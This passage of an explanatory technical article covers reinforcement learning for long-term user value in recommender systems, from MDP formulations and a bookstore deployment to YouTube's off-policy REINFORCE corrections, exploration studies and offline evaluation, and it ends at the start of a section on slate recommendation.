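# Reinforcement learning for long-term user value in recommendation

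## Recommendation as a sequence of decisions, and the first systems built that way

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items, such as videos, songs, news stories or products, to show a particular person from a catalog too large to browse. Most recommenders choose by predicting the immediate response, such as whether the user will click, buy or watch. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with decisions whose consequences arrive later. A program takes an action, receives a numerical reward, faces a new situation and acts again. Over many steps it learns a rule for acting that makes the sum of the rewards large, even when that means a smaller reward on the next step. Since the early 2000s researchers have tried to train recommenders this way, so that a system can give up a click now for a longer session, a visit tomorrow or a habit that lasts for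 months.

### How a large recommender works

On a service with millions of items, there is no time to score every item carefully for every request, so engineers split the work into two stages. Fast, fairly crude candidate generators each pull a few hundred items from the catalog. A slower, more accurate ranker then scores the pooled candidates and sorts them. The top of that order becomes the slate, the set of items the user sees at one time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes this design at YouTube, where several candidate generators select videos from a catalog on the order of a million, and a separate model scores the selected videos and builds the page.

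The service then logs what was on the slate, what the user clicked and how long they watched. Engineers use these logs to train the next version of the system. Before replacing the old version, they usually run an A/B test, a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get the new system while the others keep the old one. They then compare the two groups on watch time, purchases or other measures the company tracks.

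The training data in this loop mostly record quick responses, such as clicks. A model trained on clicks is myopic because it estimates the chance of a click on the current item but not how that item affects the user's next choice or whether the user returns. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, a paper from the streaming service Spotify, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) write that industrial recommenders are "almost invariably trained to optimize short-term metrics", although the same people use them repeatedly.

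*An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Brafman and Heckerman, 2013), a 2002 conference paper that went online in 2013, gives the example of an electronics shop that can suggest a video camera, with a 0.5 chance of a sale, or a video recorder, with a 0.6 chance. Even if the camera also earns less, the shop may do better to suggest it, because people who own one come back for accessories.

### The Markov decision process

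The standard mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has these parts:

| Part | Symbol | In a recommender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | s | what the system knows about the user when it chooses: history, context and profile |
| Action | a | the item or slate it shows |
| Reward | r(s, a) | the number that training tries to increase, such as minutes watched |
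| Transition | P(s, a, s′) | the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ |
| Policy | π | the rule, often randomized, that maps a state to the items recommended |
| Discount factor | γ | the weight between 0 and 1 by which each later reward counts less than the one before |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual choice of state, which is the sequence of items the user has interacted with so far. This is an approximation, because two people with identical histories can be in quite different moods.

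The aim is a policy with a large expected cumulative reward, the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The value function V^π(s) is the expected size of this sum for a system that starts in state s and follows policy π. Nobody has to add up an infinite series to find it, because the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the user ends up next. In symbols, for a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state:

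V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′)

with the sum running over all possible next states s′. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The Q-value is a close relative. It is the expected cumulative reward of taking some particular action a first, perhaps one that the policy would not have taken, and following the policy afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V^π(s′)

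Q-values are what a recommender needs in order to choose, since they put a number on each item it could show. For the best possible policy, they satisfy

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) max Q*(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. A system that knew Q* would only have to show the item with the highest Q-value every time. Set γ to 0 and everything after the first term vanishes, which leaves the myopic recommender.

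As a rule of thumb, the horizon for a given γ is about 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 20 for γ = 0.95. This is because the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), the same total as if that many steps counted in full and the rest not at all. The actual cutoff is gradual, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away still has about 35 percent of the weight of an immediate one. Because the horizon is measured in steps, if each step is one video and a user watches twenty in a sitting, γ = 0.95 barely reaches beyond that sitting.

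### A worked example

Suppose a video service can show a user either sensational or informative videos. In this invented example, sensational videos yield 20 minutes of viewing per visit and a visit every two days, while informative videos yield 15 minutes per visit and a visit every day. A myopic recommender, which maximizes minutes per visit, picks the sensational videos. A recommender that maximizes viewing time over ten days picks the informative ones, because they bring 150 minutes over ten visits rather than 100 minutes over five.

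The Bellman equation gives the same answer with discounting. Let one step be one day. If the service always shows informative videos, the value V of a day on which the user visits satisfies V = 15 + γV. If it always shows sensational ones, the user next visits two days later, so V = 20 + γ²V. With γ = 0.9, the values are 150 and about 105. Even with heavy discounting, the informative videos have the higher value as long as γ is above one third.

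This works only if each step is a day. If each step is a visit instead, the model leaves out the empty day between two visits. The comparison becomes 20/(1−γ) against 15/(1−γ), and the sensational videos score higher at every discount factor. Even a system with γ close to 1 can therefore ignore how soon people come back, unless its reward or step length accounts for time.

The calculation also doesn't depend on whether the videos are informative. If sensational videos were the ones that brought people back every day, a longer horizon would move the service from informative videos to sensational ones.

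### The contextual bandit

Many recommenders that learn from feedback use a simpler model, the contextual bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The system observes a context, which is similar to a state, picks an item, gets a reward, and learns which items do well in which contexts. It may experiment with items it is unsure of, and it may personalize as finely as an MDP-based system does. It differs from an MDP-based system in assuming that the next context depends on the present context but not on the action, an assumption Rawat states formally. If today's recommendation cannot change tomorrow's user, the system does best in the long run by choosing the item with the best immediate reward every time, without planning ahead.

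In the example above, a bandit rewarded in minutes per visit would settle on sensational videos, and more data would only reinforce that choice. Its model leaves out the connection between today's video and tomorrow's visit, even if that connection is clear in the logs.

Rawat calls the bandit formulation a modeling choice rather than a fact about the world. The choice makes sense because rewards come quickly and each one belongs to a single recommendation. Horizon, a reinforcement learning platform that Facebook described in 2019, includes a tool that checks whether a problem needs more than a bandit by fitting a model of next states and rewards to the logged data. If no feature of the state helps to predict the next state, the problem has no sequential structure. If no feature both responds to the action and predicts reward, the problem reduces to a bandit.

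### From mail-order catalogs to a bookstore

The mathematics of sequential decisions is older than recommender systems. Ronald Howard invented an algorithm called policy iteration during his doctoral work at MIT, according to Stanford MS&E's memorial article *Engineering good decisions*. He published a book on the method in 1960.

Policy iteration starts from any policy and solves the Bellman equation to find the value of every state under it. It then switches to the action with the highest Q-value in every state, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In the video service example with γ = 0.9, the policy of always showing sensational videos is worth about 105. Showing informative videos today and returning to sensational ones tomorrow is worth 15 + 0.9 × 105, or about 110, so the policy switches to informative videos, after which no further improvement is possible. With 50 states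 and 50 actions in each, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible policies, Rawat notes, yet policy iteration finds the best one in a handful of rounds.

Mail-order firms also faced a sequence of decisions, since a catalog can affect a customer's orders beyond the current season. *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* (Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis, 2006) traces back to 1960 the idea that these firms could gain by designing their mailings for long-run profit, based on a later account by Howard. But firms usually still looked only one catalog ahead. They estimated each customer's chance of ordering from the next catalog and mailed to everyone whose expected order covered the cost. This rule leaves out customers who are unlikely to order now but would be more likely to order later if they received a catalog. Simester and colleagues grouped customers into states by purchase and mailing history, allowed two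 actions (mail or don't mail), and defined the reward as the profit from any order minus the mailing cost. They also cite the German catalog company Rhenania, whose experience confirmed that mailing to low-valued customers can be profitable even when they are unlikely to respond immediately.

A problem with two actions is manageable, but a shop that recommends products has one action for every product it sells. The earliest attempt to use an MDP for recommendation seems to be a 2001 system by Bohnenberger and Jameson that suggested routes and stores to people walking through an airport. They coded the model by hand and tested it on students. Shani, Heckerman and Brafman deployed an MDP recommender at Mitos, an Israeli online bookstore with more than 15,000 items and some 5,000 to 6,000 visitors a day. *An MDP-Based Recommender System* (2005), the full journal version of the 2002 paper, describes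 that system.

The state was the last items the customer had put in the cart, up to three. The action was a recommendation, and the reward was the shop's net profit. After each recommendation, the customer could take the suggested book, another book, or nothing. Standard reinforcement learning begins with random behavior and improves slowly, which shops still won't accept. So Shani and colleagues first used sales made without any recommendations to build a purely predictive model, which estimated the chance that a customer with a given recent history would buy each book next. They turned it into an MDP by assuming that recommending a book multiplies its chance of purchase by a factor somewhat above 1, and that recommending something else multiplies it by a factor below 1. Once the system was live, they re-estimated these probabilities from the logs every two or three weeks.

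More than 15,000 items can form over three trillion three-item states. Nearly all of these never occur, since few people buy science fiction and a gardening manual in a row. Ignoring histories absent from the data left 89,221 three-item states with about four likely successors each, and policy iteration finished after a few rounds. The page showed three recommendations. The first was always the model's top-rated book, and the system chose the other two partly at random to keep learning about books it would otherwise never show.

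Customers tended to buy some books in a particular order. People who bought novels by Roger Zelazny, a science fiction author who draws on mythology, often went on to buy books about Greek or Hindu myth, but buyers of mythology did not seem to go on to buy Zelazny.

In the live test, the site randomly assigned each user to the MDP or the predictive model. Profit per session, excluding the first purchase, which the customer had made without help, was 28 percent higher in the MDP group. The one-sided p-value was 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve if there were no real difference between the two systems.

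There are reasons to doubt that planning ahead produced the 28 percent gain. Unlike its rival, the MDP also took account of profit margins and favored books whose sales a recommendation would raise over books that customers would have bought anyway. Shani and colleagues also ran a simulation using the transition probabilities learned at the shop. The optimal policy earned 118.5 shekels in discounted profit, compared with 117.0 for recommending whatever the customer was most likely to buy and 116.1 for maximizing immediate expected profit. Planning ahead therefore added only one or two percent in the simulation, and Shani and colleagues themselves say that the predictive model alone seems to do very well. In the live test, MDP users bought 6.8 percent more items per session at prices 4 percent higher, which together account for a gain of only about 11 percent. The excluded first purchases,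 the difference between price and profit, and chance may explain some of the rest.

A second experiment showed a clearer effect. The shop removed all recommendations for a week, and profit per session was 17 percent lower than in the following week, when recommendations were back. This is evidence that recommending books increases profit, although the two weeks may have differed in other ways. It is not evidence that planning several purchases ahead does.

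### Q-learning, and then deep Q-learning

Policy iteration needs the transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, does without them. The system keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) and corrects it after every observed step, in which action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

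The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate of the Q-value (the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the current estimate. The step size η sets the fraction of that difference to add to the current estimate. Because the formula uses the best next action whether or not the system took it, Q-learning can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced, which is called off-policy learning.

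Some early systems made recommendations on websites. Golovin and Rahm (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Web Recommendations*, combined suggestions from several algorithms in one database and used reinforcement learning to adjust them based on whether visitors accepted them. Taghipour, Kardan and Shiry Ghidary applied Q-learning to page navigation in *Usage-Based Web Recommendations* (2007). Their system treated suggesting a page as an action and received a reward when the visitor went on to a page it had suggested. *A hybrid web recommender system based on Q-learning* continued that line of work.

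Basic Q-learning keeps a table with a separate value for each pair of state and action. For the bookstore's 89,221 states and 15,000 books, the table would hold over a billion values, and customers would never generate data for most of them. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that computes a Q-value from features of the user and the item, so what it learns about one article carries over to similar articles and similar readers. Lin and colleagues collected 98 papers on reinforcement learning for recommendation and found only a few from 2005 to 2017 and a marked rise from 2018, when these deep methods took hold.

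Two lines of work from that first wave come up often, and neither planned very far ahead. Zheng and colleagues (2018) trained a deep Q-network to recommend a sequence of news articles, and Zhao and colleagues (2018) applied deep reinforcement learning to online shopping. Maystre and colleagues report that the news system made one recommendation per step and used a discount factor of 0.4, which by the rule of thumb gives a horizon of less than two recommendations. A 2019 product-feed system by Zou and colleagues used 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten. Maystre and colleagues group Zhao's work with papers in which the system fills a page from top to bottom, choosing the first item, then the second given the first, and so on. That is a sensible way to use reinforcement learning, but it covers only one visit to one page. A recommender can therefore use states and Q-values without considering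 whether users come back the next week.

### What kept these systems small

The size of the catalog was the most obvious obstacle. Q-learning takes a maximum over all actions at every update, which on YouTube means about a million videos. Most of them hardly appear in the data for any given kind of user, so the maximum tends to pick out rarely shown videos whose estimated values are too high.

Slates make this far worse because there are roughly 10²³ ways to choose ten items from a thousand, even ignoring order. Shani and colleagues got around the problem by assuming that a customer's chance of buying a book depends on whether that book is on the list, but not on which other books are. This let them score each book separately and show the top few. They also explained that the assumption can fail because a reasonably priced cookbook looks like a bargain beside several very expensive ones.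 Later slate methods, beginning with SlateQ in 2019, replace this assumption with explicit ones about how users choose from a list.

The signals that matter most for long-term value are weak and arrive late. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. A Q-value is supposed to capture the effect of one recommendation, but even a large and lasting change to a recommender, tested on many users, often has an effect that is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user behavior. Credit is also hard to assign. If someone still listens to a podcast after sixty days, that may be due partly to the recommendation that introduced it and partly to later ones that brought it up again, and the first may have been worth making only because the others followed. In a large company, different teams run the home page, search results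 and playlists, each with its own short-term target, so whoever trains the policy may not control the later recommendations.

An online shop or video service learns mainly from the logs of its earlier recommenders, called the logging policy, and those logs contain responses only to what that policy chose to show. The catalog firm that Simester and colleagues studied mailed to 59 percent of its customers in an average period, but to 93 percent in some of the most valuable groups and as few as 9 percent in some of the less valuable ones. Groups at either extreme provide few examples of the other choice. With only two possible actions, the firm could fix this by running randomized mailings, as it regularly did. A video service may have a million possible actions, most of which are missing from the log for most users, and a policy that learns naively from that log tends to keep recommending whatever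 the old system showed most. Importance weights, which scale each logged example by how much more or less often the new policy would have made the same choice, correct part of this bias, but they cannot supply responses to videos that the old system never showed.

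## Learning a recommendation policy from logged data: YouTube's policy gradient, 2018 to 2026

Google researchers faced the problem of learning from old logs at full scale on YouTube. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019), first posted in December 2018, describes a candidate generator that learned its policy from choices that other recommenders had made.

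YouTube's researchers decided against Q-learning because, in their view, it tends to become unstable once a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, and it needs a lot of tuning. Methods that adjust the policy directly stay fairly stable as long as each adjustment is small. Rawat points out that the researchers ran no experiment comparing the two approaches, so the choice rests on general experience with these algorithms.

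### The policy gradient

REINFORCE is the oldest and simplest of the direct methods. The policy π(a | s) gives each video a probability, and it depends on parameters θ, the weights of a neural network. Let τ stand for a whole sequence of states and actions, p(τ) for its probability under the policy, and R(τ) for the sum of its rewards. Training should increase the expected total

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

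where the sum runs over all possible sequences. To see which way to move θ, take the gradient. Only p(τ) depends on θ, and the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so

∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ)

The right-hand side is again an average over sequences, which means the system can estimate it from a sample. It also simplifies. The probability of a sequence is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the transition probability for each change of state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the transition probabilities, which nobody knows, drop out because they don't contain θ. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so each action needs only the rewards from that point on:

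∇J = E[ Σ R_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) ], with R_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Chen and colleagues add the discount factor at this last step to make the estimate less noisy. Each update raises the probability of the video the system chose, in proportion to the reward that followed. Because probabilities must add up to 1, videos that the updates boost less become less likely to be chosen.

### What goes wrong on logged data

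The average in this formula is over sequences that the current policy generates. YouTube's training system had no such sequences, because it received new data every few hours, changed the policy many times between releases, and learned mostly from the choices of other recommenders. It therefore averaged over sequences from the logging policy, which Chen and colleagues write as β.

Their small simulation shows the harm of not correcting for the logging policy. Items 1 to 10 each earn a reward equal to their number, and the worst item appears in the log ten times as often as the best. Uncorrected REINFORCE learns to choose each item with a probability proportional to its reward times its frequency in the log. It therefore chooses the best item 4.5 percent of the time, the same as the worst, and chooses items 5 and 6 most often. Its average reward is 5.5, the same as picking at random.

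Importance weights correct this by multiplying each logged example by π(a)/β(a). If the new policy would choose an item twice as often as it appears in the log, each logged example of that item counts double. On average, this weighting cancels out the logging frequencies. In the simulation, the corrected policy learned to choose item 10 every time.

With sequences, the full weight for the action at time t has three factors:

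ω_t = [ d_π(s_t) / d_β(s_t) ] × [ π(a_t | s_t) / β(a_t | s_t) ] × Π [ π(a_k | s_k) / β(a_k | s_k) ]

Here d_π(s) is how often policy π brings users into state s, and the product runs over all later steps k. The left factor corrects for the new policy leading users into different states, the middle factor corrects for the choice at time t, and the product corrects for the later choices, which also affected R_t.

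Weighting each sequence by the full product of ratios makes the estimate correct on average but too noisy to use in practice. Over ten choices, the ratios multiply to about 58 if the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to make each choice, and to about 0.017 if it is two thirds as likely. A sequence of the first kind counts about 3,300 times as much as one of the second, so the gradient depends mostly on the few sequences that happen to fit the new policy.

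Chen and colleagues kept only the middle factor:

∇J ≈ Σ [ π(a_t | s_t) / β(a_t | s_t) ] R_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t)

This is much more stable but somewhat biased. R_t is still the reward that followed when the old recommenders chose the later videos, so the update finds the best video to show now, assuming the old system picks everything afterwards. That is close to one round of policy iteration starting from the logging policy. Retraining on fresh logs adds further rounds, although other recommenders still supply much of the data. Chen and colleagues cite a bound on the approximation's error that grows as the new policy moves further from the old one.

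### Fitting it to millions of videos

The state in this system is a list of numbers that a recurrent neural network updates after each event in the user's history, taking in the video along with the page, device and time. Each video has its own list of numbers, v_a, of the same length. The policy is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(s·v_a / T) / Σ exp(s·v_b / T)

The temperature T, normally 1, controls how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The sum in the denominator runs over every video b in the catalog. Adding up millions of terms for each training example would take too long, so the system estimates the sum from a sample of videos. When a user arrives, a fast search finds the videos whose numbers best match the state, and the system ignores the rest.

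The importance weight also requires β, the probability that the old system would show this video in this state. YouTube had no record of it. Many recommenders had contributed to the log. The team didn't control all of them, and some always made the same choice in the same state, so their probabilities were 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues estimated β from the log by adding a second softmax that used the same user state and training it to predict which video the mix of old recommenders had shown. If one recommender always picks video A for a certain kind of user and another always picks B, the estimate reflects how often each video appears in the log for those users. Gradients from the second softmax don't flow back into the recurrent network, so training it can't distort the user state that the main policy relies on.

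Dividing by an estimated probability is risky because a video with a β of one in a million can receive an enormous weight. Chen and colleagues capped every weight at e³, or about 20. A lower cap reduces noise but brings back some of the old system's bias. The researchers also tried rescaling the weights and penalizing policies that differed too much from the logging policy, but neither improved results further.

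### The top-K correction

The policy described so far chooses one video, but the candidate generator has to supply a set. The catalog is too large to treat every possible set as a separate action. To make the problem manageable, Chen and colleagues assumed that a person interacts with at most one video in the set, and that the expected reward from a video doesn't depend on the others in the set. The first assumption is false when someone opens several videos from one page. The second is much the same simplification that Shani and colleagues made for the bookstore, and it fails for the same reason.

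Suppose the system draws K videos independently from π and removes duplicates. A given video misses one draw with probability 1 − π and misses all K with probability (1 − π)^K. The probability that it makes the set is therefore

α = 1 − (1 − π)^K

Under the two assumptions, the quantity to improve is α instead of π. Replacing π with α in the update and applying the chain rule leaves the old update multiplied by the derivative of α with respect to π:

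λ = K(1 − π)^(K−1)

With K = 16, the value YouTube used, the multiplier is about 13.8 for a video with a probability of 0.01 and under 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.3. The more probable video already has a 99.7 percent chance of being in the set, so raising its probability would barely change that chance, whereas the less probable video has only a 15 percent chance and would benefit much more from an increase.

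Their other simulation again has ten items, with rewards of 10 and 9 for the top two and 1 for each of the rest. Every item appears equally often in the log, and the task is to recommend two. The one-step correction puts nearly all the probability on the best item. The items keep their order, but the runner-up's probability is so close to zero that the policy hardly distinguishes it from the eight poor items. With the top-K correction, the runner-up keeps a large share of the probability. Rawat reads a split of roughly 0.6 to 0.4 between the top two items from the published chart, and solving for the exact optimum gives 0.53 to 0.47.

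Neither simulation includes states or involves planning. They show that the corrections handle skewed logs and sets of items.

### The live tests

The new policy ran one of YouTube's many candidate generators, which supplied videos for the home page and the panel beside a playing video. A separate ranker still decided what users saw. The reward combined several user activities and was zero for videos the user didn't click. The system summed rewards over only 4 to 10 hours, so it could learn, at most, how a recommendation affected activity later the same day.

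| Change | Compared with | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample some recommendations at random | Always show the most probable videos | No significant change in watch time |
| Train on data that includes random choices | The same amount of data without them | Watch time +0.07% |
| One-step importance weights | Examples weighted by reward only | No significant change in watch time; videos viewed +0.53% |
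| Top-K correction, K = 16 | One-step importance weights | Watch time +0.85%; videos viewed −0.16% |
| K = 1 | K = 16 | Watch time −0.66% |
| K = 2 | K = 16 | Watch time −0.35% |
| Weight cap of e⁵ (about 148) | Weight cap of e³ (about 20) | Watch time −0.52% |

The effects can't be added to get a total, because each improvement went into the live system, which then served as the control for the next test and produced the next round of training data. Rawat adds that every control was a recent version of the same policy-gradient model, so none of the tests measures how far the finished system beat an ordinary supervised recommender.

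Data from all users normally trains every model, so a control group benefits from exploration in the test group. To test random choices, Chen and colleagues therefore split users into groups of 90, 5 and 5 percent. One 5 percent group always saw the most probable videos, while the other saw some random choices. They trained two models, each on data from the 90 percent and one of the 5 percent groups. The gain from random choices was only 0.07 percent, but only a small share of the training data differed between the models.

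The importance weights nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently nominated videos. Users viewed more videos, but total watch time hardly changed, so they spent slightly less time on each one. Chen and colleagues take the rise in videos viewed as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment". That seems too generous, because users who abandon unsuitable videos sooner would produce the same numbers. The top-K correction had the opposite pattern, with users spending about 1 percent more time on each video.

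Loosening the cap on the weights brought them closer to the formula and removed some bias, but watch time fell by half a percent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the policy learned too much from a few logged choices that happened to earn high rewards.

### Adding a critic

The one-step method relies on R_t, which is noisy because it comes from one user on one occasion, and which also reflects the old system's later choices. Better weights can't easily fix these problems. Actor-critic methods replace R_t with estimates from a second neural network, the critic, which learns Q-values for the new policy. The policy itself, the actor, trains on those estimates. Minmin Chen and five colleagues used this approach in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems*, which they presented at the RecSys conference in 2022.

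In the standard form, the critic learns from single steps of the log, much as Q-learning does, but its target uses a next action drawn from the new policy instead of the one with the highest estimated value. Because the target doesn't depend on the old system's later choices, the long product of ratios isn't needed.

In exchange, the critic has to estimate the value of actions that the log may not contain. Suppose it overrates a video that the old system never showed to this kind of user. Nothing in the log contradicts the estimate, so the actor shifts toward that video. In live training, the responses of the first few users shown the video would correct the estimate. *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation* (2023) identifies this problem, which it calls extrapolation error, in earlier recommenders that applied Q-learning directly to logs. It proposes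 an actor-critic with five kinds of regularization, restrictions meant to keep such errors small.

### What exploration is worth

Such restrictions keep a policy close to the logged data. To extend the log, a service has to show people videos it is unsure about. At YouTube, Chen and colleagues always returned some of the most probable videos and drew the rest at random from a limited set of likely candidates, because fully random choices could have produced inappropriate recommendations.

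*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that ordinary A/B tests measure the benefits of exploration poorly. Users who are shown untested videos have a worse experience right away. The benefits also reach the control group, because its model is trained on the same pool of data and its users see any new video that exploration has made popular. Su and colleagues, who work at Google, designed tests that keep the benefits from spreading to the control group and ran them on a short-video platform with billions of users.

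In one design, Su and colleagues split the catalog as well as the users. Five percent of users could see only one 5 percent slice of the videos, and another 5 percent could see only a different slice. Each creator's videos all went into the same slice. One group got the normal system. The other, the exploring group, got a system that reserved some positions for new or little-watched videos until they had collected a set number of positive interactions. The number of videos that then got more than 100 further positive interactions within a week was 119 percent higher in the exploring group, and the number that got more than 1,000 was 59 percent higher. Over three months, the number that passed 10 million was 54 percent higher. The gap widened over time, partly because creators in the exploring group made more videos that found an audience.

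To connect this with users, they ran a test in the other direction, hiding a random share of the catalog from each user in the test group for four weeks, with a different share for each person. The number of satisfied daily users, as predicted by a model trained on survey answers, fell further as the weeks passed. Across the different shares, the loss was roughly proportional to the reduction in the number of videos able to find an audience.

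Su and colleagues infer from this that a larger working catalog makes users more satisfied. The inference is plausible, but removing videos is not the reverse of adding them, because a random cut removes established favorites, while exploration adds videos whose absence users had not noticed. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the line may flatten as the catalog grows.

Their more direct evidence comes from a test that separated the data. They trained one model only on logs from an exploring system and another only on logs from the normal system, then served both in the same way, without exploration. User satisfaction was higher with the model trained on exploratory data, and its lead was still growing after three months. The test used the same idea as YouTube's 90-5-5 test, but it separated the data completely and ran much longer.

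Su and colleagues also tested a more selective way to explore. Their ranker normally scores each video by the predicted chance that the user watches most of it. The new version, a neural linear bandit, also calculates how uncertain that score is, based on the amount of similar training data. It then draws a random score from a bell curve around the prediction, which is wider when the uncertainty is larger, and sorts the videos by these scores. Videos with uncertain scores therefore sometimes rank much higher than usual, while familiar ones stay near their usual place. In a six-week test, positive interactions with videos less than an hour old rose by 1.5 percent, users responded well to 1.25 percent more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose.

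This last system is a contextual bandit and does no planning, but it has long-term effects through the catalog and the training data, which a single-user MDP doesn't include. Much of the benefit of testing a video on one person goes to other people. Training a policy on each user's own cumulative reward therefore does little to encourage such tests, however close γ is to 1.

### Longer corrections on a public music dataset

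In July 2026, seven years after the YouTube paper, a Moscow group returned to the factors that paper had dropped. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a candidate generator on Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions with music tracks.

They treated each unbroken run of recommended tracks as one sequence. Tracks that users looked up themselves became part of the state but didn't count as actions. The reward for a track was 1 if the user liked it, plus a tenth of the fraction they listened to. The discount factor was 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten tracks. One neural network learned to imitate the logging policy and then stayed fixed. The new policy started as an exact copy of that network and was then trained with REINFORCE.

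Matveev and colleagues weighted each action by the product of the ratios for that step and up to nine later ones, where YouTube used a single ratio. The added ratios correct part of R_t for the old system's later choices. Like Chen and colleagues, they left out the ratios for earlier steps, so the method still doesn't account for the different states the new policy would lead users into.

They capped the product at 0.5, an odd value for a weight that averages about 1. The new policy begins as a copy, so every ratio starts at 1 and every weight starts at the cap. During training, the weights can only reduce the influence of sequences that the new policy has become less than half as likely to produce. They never increase the influence of a rare choice, as a weight of 20 could at YouTube. Higher caps made the policy worse at retrieving the tracks that users went on to hear.

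#### Estimating a policy's value without users

Matveev and colleagues had no live service to test on, so they estimated from old data how the new policy would perform. One way is to train a user simulator, here a model that predicts likes and listening time, and run the policy against it, though the estimate is only as good as the simulator. Another way is to reweight the logged rewards with importance weights, but this brings back the noise that comes from multiplying many weights together.

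A doubly robust estimate combines the two. For a single step, it is

V̂(s) + ω [ r − Q̂(s, a) ]

where the hats mark the simulator's predictions. The estimate starts from what the simulator expects of the new policy, V̂(s), and then adds the simulator's error on the track that the log actually contains, scaled by the importance weight. Say the simulator expects 0.5 from the new policy. It predicted 0.4 for the logged track, which really earned 0.6, and the weight is 2. The estimate becomes 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9. One such figure means little, but over many examples the corrections remove the simulator's systematic errors.

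The version for sequences applies a correction at each step, using the product of all ratios up to that point:

V̂_DR = average of Σ γ^t [ ω_{0:t} r_t − ω_{0:t} Q̂(s_t, a_t) + ω_{0:t−1} V̂(s_t) ]

Here ω_{0:t} is the product of the ratios from the start of the sequence to step t, and it equals 1 before the first step. The bias of this estimate is a sum of terms, each the product of an error in the model of the logging policy and an error in the Q-values. The bias is zero if either model is exactly right, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. Neither model was exact here, because both were estimated from the same log.

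| Policy | Importance weights alone | Simulator alone | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts the next recommended track | 1.3065 | 0.5279 | 0.6046 |
| Predicts only tracks users liked or finished | 1.3317 | 0.5384 | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE, no correction | 1.2900 | 0.5315 | 0.6130 |
| REINFORCE, one ratio | 1.4109 | 0.5385 | 0.6250 |
| REINFORCE, up to ten ratios | 1.4677 | 0.5395 | 0.6306 |

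REINFORCE with ten ratios does best in every column. By the doubly robust estimate, it beats the better of the two supervised models by 2 percent and the one-ratio version by 0.9 percent. REINFORCE without any correction does worse than imitating successful recommendations, which supports Chen and colleagues' view that the weights are necessary. Using fifteen ratios brought no further gain.

REINFORCE's lead over the better supervised model is only 0.012, which is hard to trust because the estimation error appears to be larger. Sessions in the log earned 0.5855 on average. The model in the top row learned to imitate the policy behind that log, so its true value should be close to that average. Assuming the imitation is good, the doubly robust estimate for this model is too high by about 0.019, and the estimate from importance weights alone is more than twice the logged average. The error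 may affect all the policies in a similar way, which would preserve the ranking. But the two estimators also disagree with each other. Raising the weight cap from 0.5 to 10 left the doubly robust estimate at 0.6306 and lowered the importance-weighted estimate to 1.1611.

#### Looking ahead at serving time

Matveev and colleagues also used the simulator to choose tracks. Before each recommendation, the system generates several possible sequences of the next eight tracks. At each step, the policy draws one of its four most probable tracks, and the simulator predicts the listener's response, which becomes part of the state for the next draw. The system picks the sequence with the highest predicted cumulative reward, plays only its first track, and then repeats the process.

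More continuations led to higher predicted rewards for every policy. The supervised model trained on liked or finished tracks caught up with REINFORCE and slightly overtook it, so planning when choosing a track may replace some of what reinforcement learning adds in training. However, Matveev and colleagues used the same simulator to choose the tracks and to score the result. Picking the highest of many imperfect predictions favors overestimates, so the predicted reward would probably rise even if listeners noticed no improvement. They acknowledge that the test is not independent evidence of a better policy. They ran no live test of any part of the method, and they plan to check next whether their offline estimates agree with A/B tests on a short-video platform.

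## Choosing a whole page of items: SlateQ and its successors, from 2019

The top-K correction let YouTube's candidate generator supply a set of videos, but it doesn't account for how videos on a page compete for the same click. A second Google team, also working with YouTube, built that competition into the Q-values. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes their method, SlateQ, which works in the ranker rather than the candidate generator.

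### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on slates

In principle, Q-learning can treat each possible slate as one action, but there are usually too many slates to make this practical. With a thousand items, about as many as a ranker might receive, there are 9.6 × 10²⁹ ordered slates of ten, as Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023) note in *Generative Slate Recommendation with Reinforcement Learning*.

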